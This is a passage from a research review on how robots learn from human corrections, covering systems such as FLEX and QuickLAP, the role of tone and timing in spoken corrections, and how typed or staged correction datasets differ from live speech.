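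Inferring what the speaker cares about can go wrong if the listener misjudges how far ahead the speaker was thinking. In the simulations, a listener that assumed a long horizon when the speaker was thinking only about the current patch did worse than one that took the words literally. A more careful listener also infers the horizon, and treats an instruction as a sign that the speaker was thinking short-term.

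If the model is right, people in one-off laboratory sessions will give fewer reasons and preferences than they would at home. A volunteer who will never see the robot again has a horizon close to 1 and good reason to just say "left", while someone whose own robot brings them coffee every morning has a long horizon.

### Sentences that change a planner's costs

Researchers were already turning corrections into changes of objective before they could hand the job to a large language model. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, used a planner that looks for the movement with the lowest cost, cost being reward with the sign reversed. A neural network took in the sentence and a picture of the table from above, and produced a map that gave every position a cost and another that did the same for speed. The planner then added the result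 to its existing costs:

total cost = task cost + cost of collisions and joint limits + cost from the sentence

The network also produced a mask, which determined how long the correction applied. For "go slower" or an instruction to avoid an object, the mask covered the whole table and the planner kept the new cost permanently. For "go to the left of the bottle", the mask covered only a route. The planner suspended its original goal until the arm had reached the left of the bottle, then dropped the new cost and resumed that goal. A single system could therefore handle both lasting preferences and temporary commands, using the sentence and the scene to tell them apart.

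Without corrections, the planner got stuck in 6.4% of the simulated problems. One sentence of correction got it unstuck in 81% of these cases, and a second sentence raised the figure to 93%. But a planner stuck behind a box mostly needs a way around it, so these results support the view that a correction is a command at least as well as the view that it says what the person cares about. Sentences telling the robot to stay away from something are a better test of preference, and the system followed 95% of them.

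The training sentences came from templates and used four household objects. On a real arm, the system handled 17 of 20 new phrasings but only 4 of 10 new objects. In one published example, the arm was passing dangerously close to some glass containers, and the person wanted it to keep clear of fragile things. The correction was "go through the bottom of spam", meaning the near side of a tin of Spam. It worked, but it named a route and didn't mention the glass. Under the system's rules it was also a temporary command, so the system would have dropped it once the arm had passed the tin.

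### Correcting what the robot pays attention to

FLEX rests on an explicit account of how a correction arises. The robot follows the path that scores best under its current features Φᵏ and weights θᵏ. The person compares this with an imagined path, the best one under their own features Φ\* and weights θ\*, and says something, ℓ, to convey the difference. The probability of each possible remark therefore depends on all four:

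P(ℓ | Φ\*, θ\*, Φᵏ, θᵏ)

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* then makes a large simplification. It assumes that the remark reveals which features matter but not how much, so both sets of weights drop out. Bayes' rule turns what is left into a way of inferring the person's features:

P(Φ\* | Φᵏ, ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | Φ\*, Φᵏ)

The system doesn't calculate these probabilities. It gives the remark and the current list of features to the language model GPT-4o, which proposes a new list through three edits, always in the same order:

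1. ADD checks whether the present features already account for the remark. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to measure it.
2. GENERALIZE asks for the intention behind the remark and widens any feature that is too narrow for it.
3. MASK goes through the features one at a time and removes those that no longer matter.

A five-stage example that the researchers wrote shows why a robot might need all three. Between stages, somebody rearranges the table.

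| What the person says | What should change |
|---|---|
| "Go near the bowl." | ADD distance to the bowl |
| "Don't spill on my laptop." | ADD distance to the laptop |
| "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | MASK the bowl |
| "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | Nothing |
| "Don't spill on my phone too." | GENERALIZE the laptop to all electronics |

The first remark is a mistake, because the person doesn't care about the bowl, and the third remark takes it back. In the fourth stage, the phone lies next to the laptop. The arm avoids the phone only because it is avoiding the laptop, but the person is satisfied and can't see the problem until the laptop is gone. People correct what they see a robot do, so the robot can't conclude from silence or praise that it has the right features.

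This account leaves out a lot as a theory of speech. It assumes that the wording of a correction depends only on what the person considers and the robot doesn't, and not on how fast the arm is moving, how close the cup is to the keyboard or whether the person has already said the same thing twice.

The study, with 12 participants, five of them new to robots, compared FLEX with two simpler methods. ALGAE can only add features, while MFE starts from an exhaustive list and can only remove them. Participants used seven-point scales and rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding their intent and leaving other behaviour undisturbed. FLEX scored significantly higher than MFE only on understanding intent. It also had the highest averages for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences weren't significant.

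These ratings are fair evidence that people like a robot that edits its features in all three ways. But participants typed their remarks to match an assigned preference, so the ratings are poor evidence that people naturally correct robots by naming features. Participants could also replay the robot's path as often as they liked and view it from several angles before writing, whereas someone whose own laptop is at risk may have to work out what is bothering them while the arm is still moving.

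The study also helped participants by showing the goal path on the screen. In FLEX's account, the person only imagines the better path and has to put the difference into words. Participants in the study could watch both paths and look for the object that only one avoided. That might have encouraged them to name objects, or to describe the gap between the paths ("further left"), so the direction of the bias is unclear.

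### How much a feature matters

FLEX sets the weights from demonstrations, not from corrections, so it can't use the "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop", although those words are the only new information in the correction.

Hwang and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Their robot describes its surroundings with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the human. A language model reads the person's sentence and marks the relevant numbers. The robot then learns a reward function from demonstrations, with a penalty whenever changing an irrelevant number alters the reward. This method needed up to 4.7 times less data than one that used the sentence only as an extra input.

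Demonstrations could in principle show how much each feature matters, but the simulated tests didn't cover this. Each of the five features had a weight of +1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the one where every weight is 0. With these weights, "away from the laptop" and "even further away from the laptop" mean the same thing.

QuickLAP, the system by Abi Nader and colleagues that combines speech with a push, does try to get an amount from the words. One call to a language model picks out the features that the remark concerns. A second call gives each feature a shift, μ, for how far its weight should move, and a confidence, m, between 0 and 1, for how precisely the words specify that shift. The system combines these with ΔΦ, the change that the person's push made to the feature:

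new weight = old weight + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1)

Here σ² is roughly ((1 − m) / m)², so it is large when the words are vague. Λ is small for features the remark concerns and very large for the others, so the others' weights barely change. An invented example has a push that raised the distance feature by 0.5, a suggested shift of 2, and Λ = 1.

| Confidence in the words (m) | σ² | Change in weight |
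|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 0.52 |

The weight moves by almost the full shift of 2 when the words are clear, but only by about as much as the push alone suggests when they are vague. "Even further away" can have an effect because the language model is also given the current weights and can propose raising one that is already high. But the size of the shift is the language model's guess, and the system caps it at five times the effect of the push, so it still depends partly on the person's push.

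In simulated driving tests with phrases the researchers had chosen, the average error in the learned weights was 0.51 with pushes alone. Adding "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17, and adding "Be careful" reduced it to 0.28. "Be careful" doesn't name a feature, but the language model also received information about which features the push had changed. Without that information, it couldn't connect vague phrases to the right features. A robot that treats speech as evidence about rewards may need to know a good deal about what was happening when the person spoke.

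### Reasons that come with a takeover

The human interventions in *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) at first seem to support this view. A person watches a robot arm run by a vision-language-action policy, takes over when it goes wrong, corrects the problem and hands control back. For each takeover, the person describes the cause in their own words and labels the type of correction. The published examples include "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate" and "avoid colliding with the steam handle". Both describe what matters without specifying how the robot should move.

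The system turns each type of correction into a cost with a gate, a condition that determines when the cost applies. For instance, keeping a mug upright may matter only while the arm is putting it down. Gates help keep the robot from applying a lasting preference where the speaker never meant it to apply. Besides the speaker's words, the system uses the moment of the takeover, which helps to set the gate.

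The results support the claim that reasons carry over to new situations. After a single correction about the steam handle, the system prevented the same collision in all ten new scenes. On three simulated tasks, a policy retrained on the movements from the same takeovers improved in the original situations but failed when objects or scenes changed, whereas OopsieRecover kept working. This difference can't be attributed entirely to the words, because the two methods also use the movements differently.

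The descriptions are a limited record of how people talk because people are prompted to give a cause. They also have the controls, so they can stop the mug from hitting the machine without speaking and then give a considered explanation.

### What happens when there is no time to explain

Critics of this view can argue that people seldom say what they care about when a cup is about to tip over. Results from Abi Nader and colleagues give them some support. A version of QuickLAP that updated its weights from language alone did about as well as the full system with simulated phrases and with expert users, but significantly worse with non-experts in the driving simulator. The researchers attribute this to indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane". The non-experts used these phrases even though they had seen the goal behaviour beforehand and had time to think about what mattered.

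The mushroom model would predict something similar if it included emergencies. It treats every patch as equally important and every remark as equally quick to make. If the present moment mattered far more than later ones, as when coffee is about to spill, the model would favor instructions more. Real speakers can also make more than one remark, so they can say "stop!" first and "not over the laptop" once the cup is safe.

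Short remarks don't have to be about movement. Hwang and colleagues tested their system on short commands such as "Stay close", which leaves out the object, and "Table", which names only the object. By comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path, a language model recovered the full meaning of such commands 76% of the time. A program generated the commands, so they aren't evidence of what people say. But "laptop!" is as quick to shout as "left!", so people under time pressure could use fewer words and still name the same things.

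Only counts of live speech can settle the objection, and the way researchers count will affect the answer. They would need to record:

- **The whole incident.** If someone says "stop, stop, left, not over the laptop", a count of separate remarks makes the feature look rare, although the person did name it.
- **What was at stake.** A gripper that closes a centimetre short of a carrot gives the speaker little to name except a movement. The fair comparison uses incidents in which an object or a property was the reason for the correction.
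- **The time left.** This is the interval between the start of the remark and the moment when the harm would have happened, so that researchers can compare remarks made with half a second to spare with those made with five.
- **The order.** A reason that arrives after "stop" is still part of the correction, but it comes too late for a robot that has to act on the first word.
- **The expected future.** Some speakers should believe that the robot will do the job once, and others that it will do it every day.

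The critics are right about live corrections if the share of incidents in which speakers name a feature, such as the laptop, falls steeply as the time left gets shorter, even when they expect to use the robot again. This view would then mainly describe what people say afterwards. The objection fails if people still shout "laptop!" about as often as "left!" when little time is left.

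## The view that timing and tone carry what the words leave out

On the third view of corrections, much of the message lies in when people speak and how they sound, so a robot that receives only text misses it. Someone who yells "laptop!" as a cup starts to tip wants the arm to stop at once, but someone who says the same word slowly, while the arm is still far away, may only want it to take a little care.

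The shortest corrections don't specify what was wrong, so their meaning depends on when the person speaks. "No" rejects a turn if the person says it while the robot is turning, and a grasp if they say it as the gripper closes. OLAF and *Yell At Your Robot* work from text, but they also depend on timing, since both search the two seconds before an interruption for the mistake.

Tone matters for a different reason: it can change what a word means, and sometimes reverse it.

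### "Nice" as go and "nice" as stop

The clearest examples come from Sanoubari and colleagues' study of a four-legged robot. Participants had to guide it to a red, a green and a blue ball in turn and then back to the centre of the room, avoiding cones on the way. They could communicate however they liked.

The researchers wanted to know what software would need in order to replace the person operating the robot, and hadn't planned to study tone. They tried to match each transcribed command to one of the operator's keys, but commands such as "go around" didn't clearly match any one key. Watching the video helped, but they needed the audio to tell when "nice" meant "keep going" and when it meant "stop". People said a quiet, drawn-out "nice... nice..." to keep the robot going, and used the tone of "stop!" when they wanted it to stop.

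The researchers matched what they heard to patterns that Nigel Ward, who studies English prosody, had already described. A "minor third" is a musical interval of three semitones.

| Pattern | How it sounds | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Fast and fairly quiet, with slowly rising pitch, often breathy | Marks something as urgent | "Left-left-left-left!" |
| Minor third, to stop | Level pitch that steps down, with a brief dip in loudness | Tells the listener to stop | A harsh "stop!" close to a wall |
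| Minor third, to call | Two long syllables, the first one higher | Gets the listener's attention | "Dog-go", from across the room |
| Minor third, to scold | Clipped syllables, each with a catch in the throat | Reprimands | "Bad dog!" |
| Backchannel | Long, quiet and level, slightly creaky | Encourages the listener to continue | "Nice... nice..." |
| Positive assessment | High, then louder and clear, with an abrupt end | Praises | "Good boy!", with a pat on the back |

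According to Ward, people use the minor third when one simple action is obviously right and needs doing immediately. A robot about to walk into a wall is in that situation, but the cue helps only if the robot can work out what the obvious action is.

One participant began by calmly telling the robot to "turn a bit to the left and stop", then sped up to "Left-left-left-left!" when it took another step towards a cone. A transcript would preserve some of that urgency by showing "left" four times, but a robot working from the text might turn four times, or four times as far, when the person wanted the same turn sooner. Tone also varies by degree, so in principle it could indicate how far left to turn, or how much the laptop matters to someone who only says "not over the laptop".

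The researchers sorted examples into themes by listening and watching, and they report no counts of the patterns or measurements of pitch or loudness. The table's descriptions therefore come mostly from Ward's work on conversation and may not fit robot corrections well. A fairly quiet voice, for example, would be odd for someone trying to save a robot from a collision. The study shows that tone can reverse the meaning of a correction, at least among people used to such robots, but not how often that happens.

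### Pitch and movement in a two-player game

In an earlier study, *Action-Coordinating Prosody*, Ward and Abu (2016) did measure voices and movements together. They recorded 19 sessions of Fireboy and Watergirl, a computer game in which two people run and jump through a maze and must help each other past some obstacles. One experienced player took part in every session, with a new partner each time, and tended to lead. Each player had a separate microphone, and the computer logged every key press.

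The analysis covered 87 minutes of play. For every hundredth of a second, software calculated 232 numbers describing the six seconds or so around that moment, such as how loud, fast, high or creaky each voice was and how much each player was running or jumping. Principal component analysis then found groups of numbers that tended to rise and fall together. Ward and Abu looked at the moments where each group stood out most and worked out what the players were doing.

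Most of the links between voice and movement were loose, but one pattern concerned starting and stopping. The experienced player got a partner moving with a high-pitched phrase such as "go for it". When the experienced player's pitch dropped suddenly, the partner then stopped moving. The drop could come within a stretched-out "thennnn" or before the "now" in "okay, so now". Neither word means "stop", so if the partner was responding to the voice, they were responding to its pitch. In another pattern, when a partner was failing to do something, the experienced player raised their pitch and repeated a word, often breathily, as in "jump jump jump", which is very close to "left-left-left-left!".

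The pattern for starting and stopping was seldom strong and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the data. It always involved the same experienced player, whose habits may be unusual. Ward and Abu acknowledge that it is only a correlation. A partner may have stopped because of the same obstacle that made the experienced player's voice drop. Researchers could test this by changing the pitch of a recorded phrase but not its words, and seeing whether people still stop.

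### A louder "no"

Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, went further and limited teachers to the words "yes" and "no". Fourteen people taught an on-screen robot to collect a nut and deliver it to a squirrel without hitting any of three bombs. A second participant secretly steered the robot but saw an empty grid, and so could rely only on the teacher's voice. The teachers believed that software was analyzing how they spoke. The researchers had asked them to speak as they would to a two-year-old, which probably made them more expressive than usual.

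Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" more loudly and with more energy than "yes", and seven used a different pitch. People evidently put more voice into a rejection. But a robot can already tell "no" from "yes" by the word, so tone adds something only if it also reflects how bad the move was. The researchers measured this with a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = value of the chosen move − value of the best available move

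Each move has a score, which is 0 for the best move and more negative for worse mistakes. Loudness and energy correlated with this score for only three of the 14 teachers, at 0.15, 0.25 and −0.25, so the relationship for one teacher ran in the opposite direction from the other two. Across the whole group there was no significant correlation.

Tone still seemed to help a learning program called TAMER. Knierim and colleagues trained it on feedback from the four teachers whose data had no gaps, adjusting for each person's normal voice. Adding tone significantly increased the number of best moves it learned from three of the four teachers, but the average gain across all four wasn't significant.

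In a pilot study, one person said "yes" and "no" while playing three Atari games. The pitch of "no" rose with the size of the loss in Seaquest (correlation of −0.77) and Space Invaders (−0.38), but there was no significant link in Ms. Pac-Man. Programs that learned from this player scored higher in all three games when they also received the remarks. Those remarks included the words as well as the pitch, so the improvement can't be attributed to tone alone.

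This modestly supports using tone to judge how large the robot's mistake is. People differ too much for a robot to treat a loud "no" from a stranger as a sign of a big mistake. It might do better to compare each "no" with the same person's earlier ones.

### Tone when the words are ambiguous

Tone adds more when the words could mean two things. *Enhancing Speech Instruction Understanding and Disambiguation in Robotics via Speech Prosody* (Sasu, Yamoah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Place the coke can beside the pringles on the counter". This could mean putting the can next to the Pringles, which are on the counter, or taking the can that is already next to the Pringles and moving it to the counter. Twenty-two people each recorded 35 sentences of this kind in both senses, making 1,540 recordings.

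A trained model used the words and their prosody to label each object as part of the goal or as a detail that identifies something else. A language model then used the transcript and the labels to choose between the two plans. With transcripts alone, all three language models tested were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With the best set of labels, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and the other two about 62%, on sentences that weren't in the training data.

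These sentences were first instructions, not corrections, and the speakers knew they had to make the two meanings sound different. People who haven't noticed a second meaning have no reason to try. Still, corrections are usually shorter and have less grammar to narrow down the meaning, so tone may matter at least as much in them.

### When people step in

The best evidence on timing comes from physical rather than spoken corrections. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analyses physical corrections by 120 people, each of whom supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a block into a hole of the right shape and colour. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong colour, and participants could take hold of the gripper and move it whenever they wanted. The data contain 3,585 of these corrections.

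The researchers first asked what makes people step in. A model that used seven measurements of the arm's motion, including its direction, its steadiness and how clearly it showed where it was heading, predicted interventions better than the efficiency of the robot's path alone. This result challenges the common assumption that people become more likely to intervene as the path becomes less efficient. No single measurement was essential. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions, which suggests that people focus more on how the arm is moving than on how far it has left to go.

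They then tested whether the moment of intervention helps to reveal which hole the person has in mind. Their model gives each possible target a score:

score = (chance of stepping in at that moment)^0.8 × (chance of that initial push)^0.2

Both probabilities assume that the target is the one the person wants. The exponents give timing more weight than the push. In this invented example, the person grabs the arm just after it passes over a blue hole, and the first push points slightly more towards a green hole than back to the blue one.

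| Possible target | Chance of stepping in then | Chance of that push | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

If the person wanted either the blue hole or the green one, the push alone gives a 44% chance that they wanted the blue one. Taking the timing into account raises that to 80%, because someone who wanted the green hole would have had little reason to step in just then.

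In the real data, timing and the initial push together identified the target better than either did alone, as long as the researchers left out corrections from the last tenth of the arm's path. With those late corrections included, the combination did worse than the push alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the gripper, since people usually let go very close to the right hole. Timing is therefore most useful early on, when the robot has little other information.

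In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) separated what people show by when they correct a robot from what they show by how they correct it. They used 876 corrections from the same participants, all from the first 90% of the arm's path. To model timing, they assumed that the robot's motion had been getting steadily worse until the person stepped in. To model how people correct, they assumed that each point on the corrected path was better than the matching point on the robot's planned path. They trained models on each set of comparisons and used them to work out the target and predict how soon the person would intervene.

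The "when" model was better at predicting interventions, with an average error of 0.94 seconds in one set of tests, against 1.18 for the "how" model. Both were good at finding the target. A combined model did both tasks well, including with people whose corrections it hadn't trained on, but it wasn't significantly better than the best single model at either. Scrambling the order of events before the intervention made the combined model's predictions worse, so a robot that hears "no" should probably consider the last few seconds of its behaviour as well as the moment the word began.

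Timing also depends on what people expect of the robot. Wang and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seemed more competent. Silence is no more reliable a signal than timing. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that existing methods can treat a lack of correction as approval, which assumes that people can tell when a correction is needed.

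### From hands to voices

The general finding about timing should carry over to speech, because a person has to notice a problem and decide to act before either grabbing the arm or saying "no". Timing may matter even more for speech, because it helped most when the robot had little other information, and a bare "no" gives less information than a push, which at least has a direction.

The numbers probably won't apply to spoken corrections. Many participants waited until the arm had almost finished and then corrected the block by hand. Someone who can only speak has to leave the robot time to respond, so spoken corrections should come earlier. People also speak to praise, instruct and think aloud, whereas they nearly always touch the gripper to correct it. In Raux and Nakano's recordings, only about 13% of dialogue acts were action corrections, so a robot would have to identify the corrections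 before it could time them.

A robot needs to time a spoken correction from when the person started speaking. The system that Abi Nader and colleagues built took three to six seconds from the start of a remark to process it. If a robot links a "no" to whatever it is doing when the text arrives, it will often pick the wrong movement. The start time is easy to record, but a plain transcript leaves it out.

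Researchers could test the effect of timing directly by keeping the words the same and changing only when they start. In a study of this kind in *FLUID* (2026), three raters judged the timing of spoken guidance from recorded cooking sessions. Researchers could adapt this to robots by playing the same "no" at different points in a robot's movement and asking people what the speaker was objecting to.

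### Whether speech models have solved the problem

One reply is that the problem comes from older speech recognition. Newer models take in audio directly, so they don't have to discard tone.

Some robots now benefit from hearing how a correction is spoken. In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested HEAR, a robot policy that uses raw sound. In one simulated task, the robot picks up one of two identical bottles and a voice says "Yes!", meaning that it has the right one, or "Yes?", meaning that it should switch. HEAR succeeded in 89% of trials, against 70% for a strong vision-language-action policy that received a transcript. The transcript policy beat the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because speech recognisers sometimes add a question mark. In another task, a voice said "reset" while the robot was moving, and HEAR succeeded in 88% of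 trials against 74%. That difference probably has little to do with tone, since the word was clear.

Direct audio can also save time. *Late Breaking Results* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that turns speech into movement without a transcript and responds three times faster than one with a separate speech recogniser. But planning can also cause delay. HEAR plans its movements in short batches, and on a real arm a sound could take about 2.3 seconds to affect what the robot did, which may be too long for someone shouting "left-left-left-left!"

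A model that receives the tone also won't necessarily use it. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers asking an assistant for help with things like booking flights. A customer might say "That could work..." in a hesitant voice, which should prompt the assistant to ask what was wrong. Two models that accept audio found the best option 14.3% of the time from transcripts alone and 15.1% when they also had the audio. When the models first judged from the audio whether the customer was satisfied and wrote down the answer, success rose to 39.6%. Tone made little difference when customers stated their needs in words. The voices were synthetic. The researchers also didn't try the extra step with transcripts alone, so some of the gain may come from making the models consider whether the customer was satisfied.

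*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested four audio models on telling questions from statements, or one emotion from another, when the words gave no clue. In eight of 11 combinations of model and task, the researchers could identify the right category from the model's internal activity. In seven of those eight, the model's answers were still less accurate than when it was given a written description of the tone. The models in both studies were fairly small, with roughly six to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

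Different training seems to help models interpret tone. *ProsodyLM* (2025) reports that a language model learns little about prosody from speech converted in the usual way, and much more from a transcript followed by a description of how each word sounded. The model in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) receives a compact numerical summary of the speaker's prosody. With about 1,000 hours of training audio, it did better at understanding tone than the other speech models in the comparison.

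These results support the claim that plain transcripts lose part of the message, but they also suggest a robot may not need raw audio to recover it. It could receive the word "nice" with a note that the pitch stepped down just as the robot reached the wall. To use the note, the robot would have to learn what people mean by that tone when they talk to a moving machine, and 194 commands from ten colleagues are too few for it to learn this.

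## Whether typed, staged and after-the-fact corrections match live speech

Some collections of "verbal corrections" are far larger than 194 commands but contain very little live speech. In most, people typed the corrections, researchers wrote some of the words, or annotators added the corrections after watching a recording.

This is a problem for all three views of corrections. Suppose two people see an arm carry a cup towards a laptop. One is in the room and shouts "left!" The other watches a replay and types "keep the cup away from the laptop". Both may have worried about the same spill, but the shout looks like evidence that corrections are commands, and the typed sentence that they express what people care about. Collecting only one kind of correction therefore partly determines which view a study supports. Researchers also can't use data without tone or timing to test the view that these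 carry much of the message.

Typing is the most common departure from live speech. In *Exploring Miscommunication and Collaborative Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction*, Koulouri and Lauria (2009) recorded people guiding a simulated robot through a town by text chat. For *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) had crowdworkers type corrections to a robot that made mistakes by design. In *ExTraCT*, Yow, Garg and colleagues (2024) themselves supplied more than half of the corrections in one of their studies.

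Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues (2022) used a program to generate 10,000 examples from a fixed vocabulary for *Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands*, and Constantin and Waibel (2020) used one to expand 210 human examples with templates for *Error-correction and extraction in request dialogs*. For *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) had annotators write commands to match videos of a robot arm. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2024) recorded speech for *Beyond Text*, but their speakers were giving directions rather than correcting a robot.

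| Collection | Setting | Spoken or typed | Live or retrospective | Who gave the words | Number of corrections | Did researchers plan the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raux and Nakano | Simulated shop robot | Spoken | Live | 18 colleagues, in pairs | 826 | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Real arms packing a bag | Spoken | Live | Practised operators | 2,028 segments | No |
| Koulouri and Lauria | Simulated robot in a town | Typed | Live | 16 users | No total (93 dialogues) | No |
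| Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues | Simulated blocks | Typed | Live, but the robot waits | 178 crowdworkers | 1,264 | Yes |
| Yow and colleagues, simulation | Arm paths on a screen | Not stated | After each path | 15 people and the researchers | 225 | No set error |
| Yow and colleagues, real arm | Objects on a table | Typed | After each path | 5 people and the researchers | 45 | Yes |
| FLEX user study | Simulated arm | Typed | After a replay | 12 people | Five rounds on each of three tasks | Yes |
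| Constantin and Waibel | Imagined kitchen robot | Not stated | No robot acted | 7 people, then templates | 210, expanded to 74,309 | Imagined |
| Bucker and colleagues, training data | Computer-generated paths | Generated text | No person watched | A program | 10,000 | Yes |
| Lynch and colleagues | Real arm pushing blocks | Typed | After a video | 64 annotators | None (414,798 labelled actions) | No errors to correct |
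| Sun and colleagues | Directions inside buildings | Spoken | No robot moved | 20 volunteers | None of a robot (500 clips) | No |

Only the top two rows contain spoken corrections of a robot at work, and the operators in Shi and colleagues' study had also recorded the phrases in the robot's training data. In *Human strategies for correcting ‘human-robot’ errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) studied another setting in which people respond to failures.

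### Mistakes that researchers planned

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues used ten blank blocks on a virtual table, so even a careful description might fit more than one. A worker typed which block to move and where to put it. The robot pointed to a block and asked whether it was the right one, and if it wasn't, the worker typed a correction. The worker could then correct the position in the same way. The 795 dialogues contain 629 corrections of the block and 635 of the position.

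Some of these corrections could easily be live speech, such as "move it to the right a little". Others are complete descriptions, such as "The block that is a row closer to you and to the right." The robot stood still until workers answered, so they had time for full descriptions and no need to say "stop". Their corrections are also partly answers, because the robot had asked them a question.

Workers also had to say whether the robot had acted correctly before they typed a correction, and those who got this wrong too often received a warning and lost access to further tasks. The collection therefore can't show how often people notice errors or let them pass. It also can't show how often people correct a robot, because the selection of dialogues probably favoured mistakes. The robot was supposed to be right 70% of the time, yet 79% of the published dialogues contain a correction of the block.

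The biggest difference from real conversation is that the robot always chose the right block or position after one correction, however badly the worker had phrased it. When 22 other people played the robot's part to test how clear the wording was, they picked the right block 68% of the time from the instructions and 75% of the time after corrections. A real listener would thus still have been wrong about a quarter of the time, and the collection has none of the second attempts the worker would then have had to make, perhaps with shorter words or more annoyance.

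In the *ExTraCT* simulation, 15 people looked at a robot arm's path in three scenes. Each person gave two corrections of their own per scene and three supplied by the researchers, partly to show what kinds of correction were possible. Of the 225 corrections, 135 came from the researchers and 90 from the participants, and only 59 were distinct.

The participants' own corrections still differed from the examples they had seen. The system matches each remark to one change, either a direction or a distance from an object. Twelve corrections asked for something else, such as "Move below the fridge", and ten asked for two changes at once, such as "Move away from bottle and then closer to cup". About a quarter of the participants' corrections therefore didn't fit the system, although the researchers' examples presumably did. The corrections might have differed more if participants had seen no examples.

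In the study with a real arm, five people did a practice scene and then had to fix each path with exactly three corrections, given one at a time between finished movements. Their corrections may be good examples of what people would type, but the study's rules set the number of corrections.

Bucker and colleagues also tested their system on people. Ten participants had to redirect an arm that was about to carry a bottle of wine dangerously close to a tower of crystal glasses. They took 81 seconds on average to fix the path using language, much longer than they would have if the bottle were already moving towards the glasses.

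The generated training examples are an even poorer guide to live speech. They combine directions relative to an object, words like "a bit" and "very", and a thousand object names. Yow and colleagues examined a later, larger dataset of this kind, which includes sentences nobody would say, such as "Stay very closer to the Egyptian cat". Such sentences can still teach software to tell "closer" from "further away".

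### Corrections without a robot at work

The seven contributors to the kitchen-robot dataset did not watch a robot. Each wrote or spoke 20 requests to bring an object somewhere and 10 to cook a recipe, with a correction for each. In one example, the robot has put the knives in the wrong drawer, and the correction is "No, into the drawer right of the sink". Constantin and Waibel also counted answers to a robot's question and changes of mind ("I changed my mind, the forks") as corrections, although the robot has done nothing wrong in those cases.

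They used the examples to write 15 templates for requests and 45 for corrections, then filled them with different objects, places and recipes to make 74,309 pairs. The templates therefore determine how often a phrase appears. The corrections can only replace an object, a place or a recipe, so "a bit more" and "slower" cannot appear. The dataset is useful for testing whether software can work out which part of a request has changed, and the trained model did this correctly for 93% of test pairs.

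*Beyond Text* recorded twenty volunteers, ten men and ten women, giving directions to places in buildings they had visited, as if a robot had asked the way. The 500 clips last 10 to 30 seconds each and contain the hesitations and false starts that typing removes. But when speakers say something like "Take a right—uhh, I mean take a left", they are correcting themselves, not the listener.

Sun and colleagues sorted the clips into 285 in which the words revealed uncertainty and 215 in which only the voice did. These figures don't show how often people hesitate, because the researchers set out to collect hesitant speech. The clips are better evidence of how much information is missing from a transcript. The researchers had a language model choose the robot's next step from five options and compared its choices with those of human listeners. On the clips where only the voice sounded unsure, the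 model's choices matched the listeners' 37% of the time when it had only the transcript and 73% of the time when it also had notes about pitch, loudness and duration.

The researchers gave their speech recogniser a sample sentence full of "umm" and "hmm" to make it more likely to keep such sounds. Without a step like this, a transcript of live speech can look almost as tidy as typed text, and anyone who then compares the two will underestimate the difference.

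### Typing while the robot moves

In Koulouri and Lauria's navigation dialogues, 16 people guided what they believed was a robot, while 16 others secretly operated it. The operators were also newcomers and could see only the area around the robot, so their wrong turns were real misunderstandings rather than planned mistakes.

However, typing is slow. In one exchange, the operator asked "Before the bridge?" and drove on. The user sent "this is the wrong place" nineteen seconds after the question, when the robot had already covered about a quarter of the map's height. A speaker might have said "no" as the robot set off. The user instead commented on where the robot had ended up, without giving a direction or a reason.

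The wording isn't entirely natural either, because the researchers asked users to avoid "north", "south", "up" and "down". Anyone counting direction words in these dialogues would have to allow for that.

Some users had a small display of the robot's surroundings, and others had to rely on the operator's messages. Operators went wrong about four to six times per task with the display and about once without it, and misunderstandings affected 8% to 9% of messages with it and about 2% without. Without the display, operators described their position more fully, which probably prevented mistakes. Koulouri and Lauria also suggest that users who could see the result at once were more willing to try a command and fix it afterwards. Only ten pairs had the display and six did not, so the exact figures mean little. Still, whether people can watch the robot seems to affect both how many mistakes there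 are to correct and what people say about them.

### Commands written after the fact

For *Interactive Language*, people operated a real arm that pushed coloured blocks around a board. Annotators later picked out 24 actions in each video, marked where each began and ended, and wrote a command that would have produced it, such as "nudge red star along with red circle a bit up".

Lynch and colleagues compared these commands with those people gave the finished robot while it worked. They also included commands that annotators wrote for clips cut at random points.

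| Commands | Involve contact with a block | Refer to an object or location | Combine several actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for clips cut at random | 86% | 47% | 16% |
| Written for actions that annotators chose | 91% | 83% | Under 1% |
| Given to the working robot | 89% | 84% | Under 1% |

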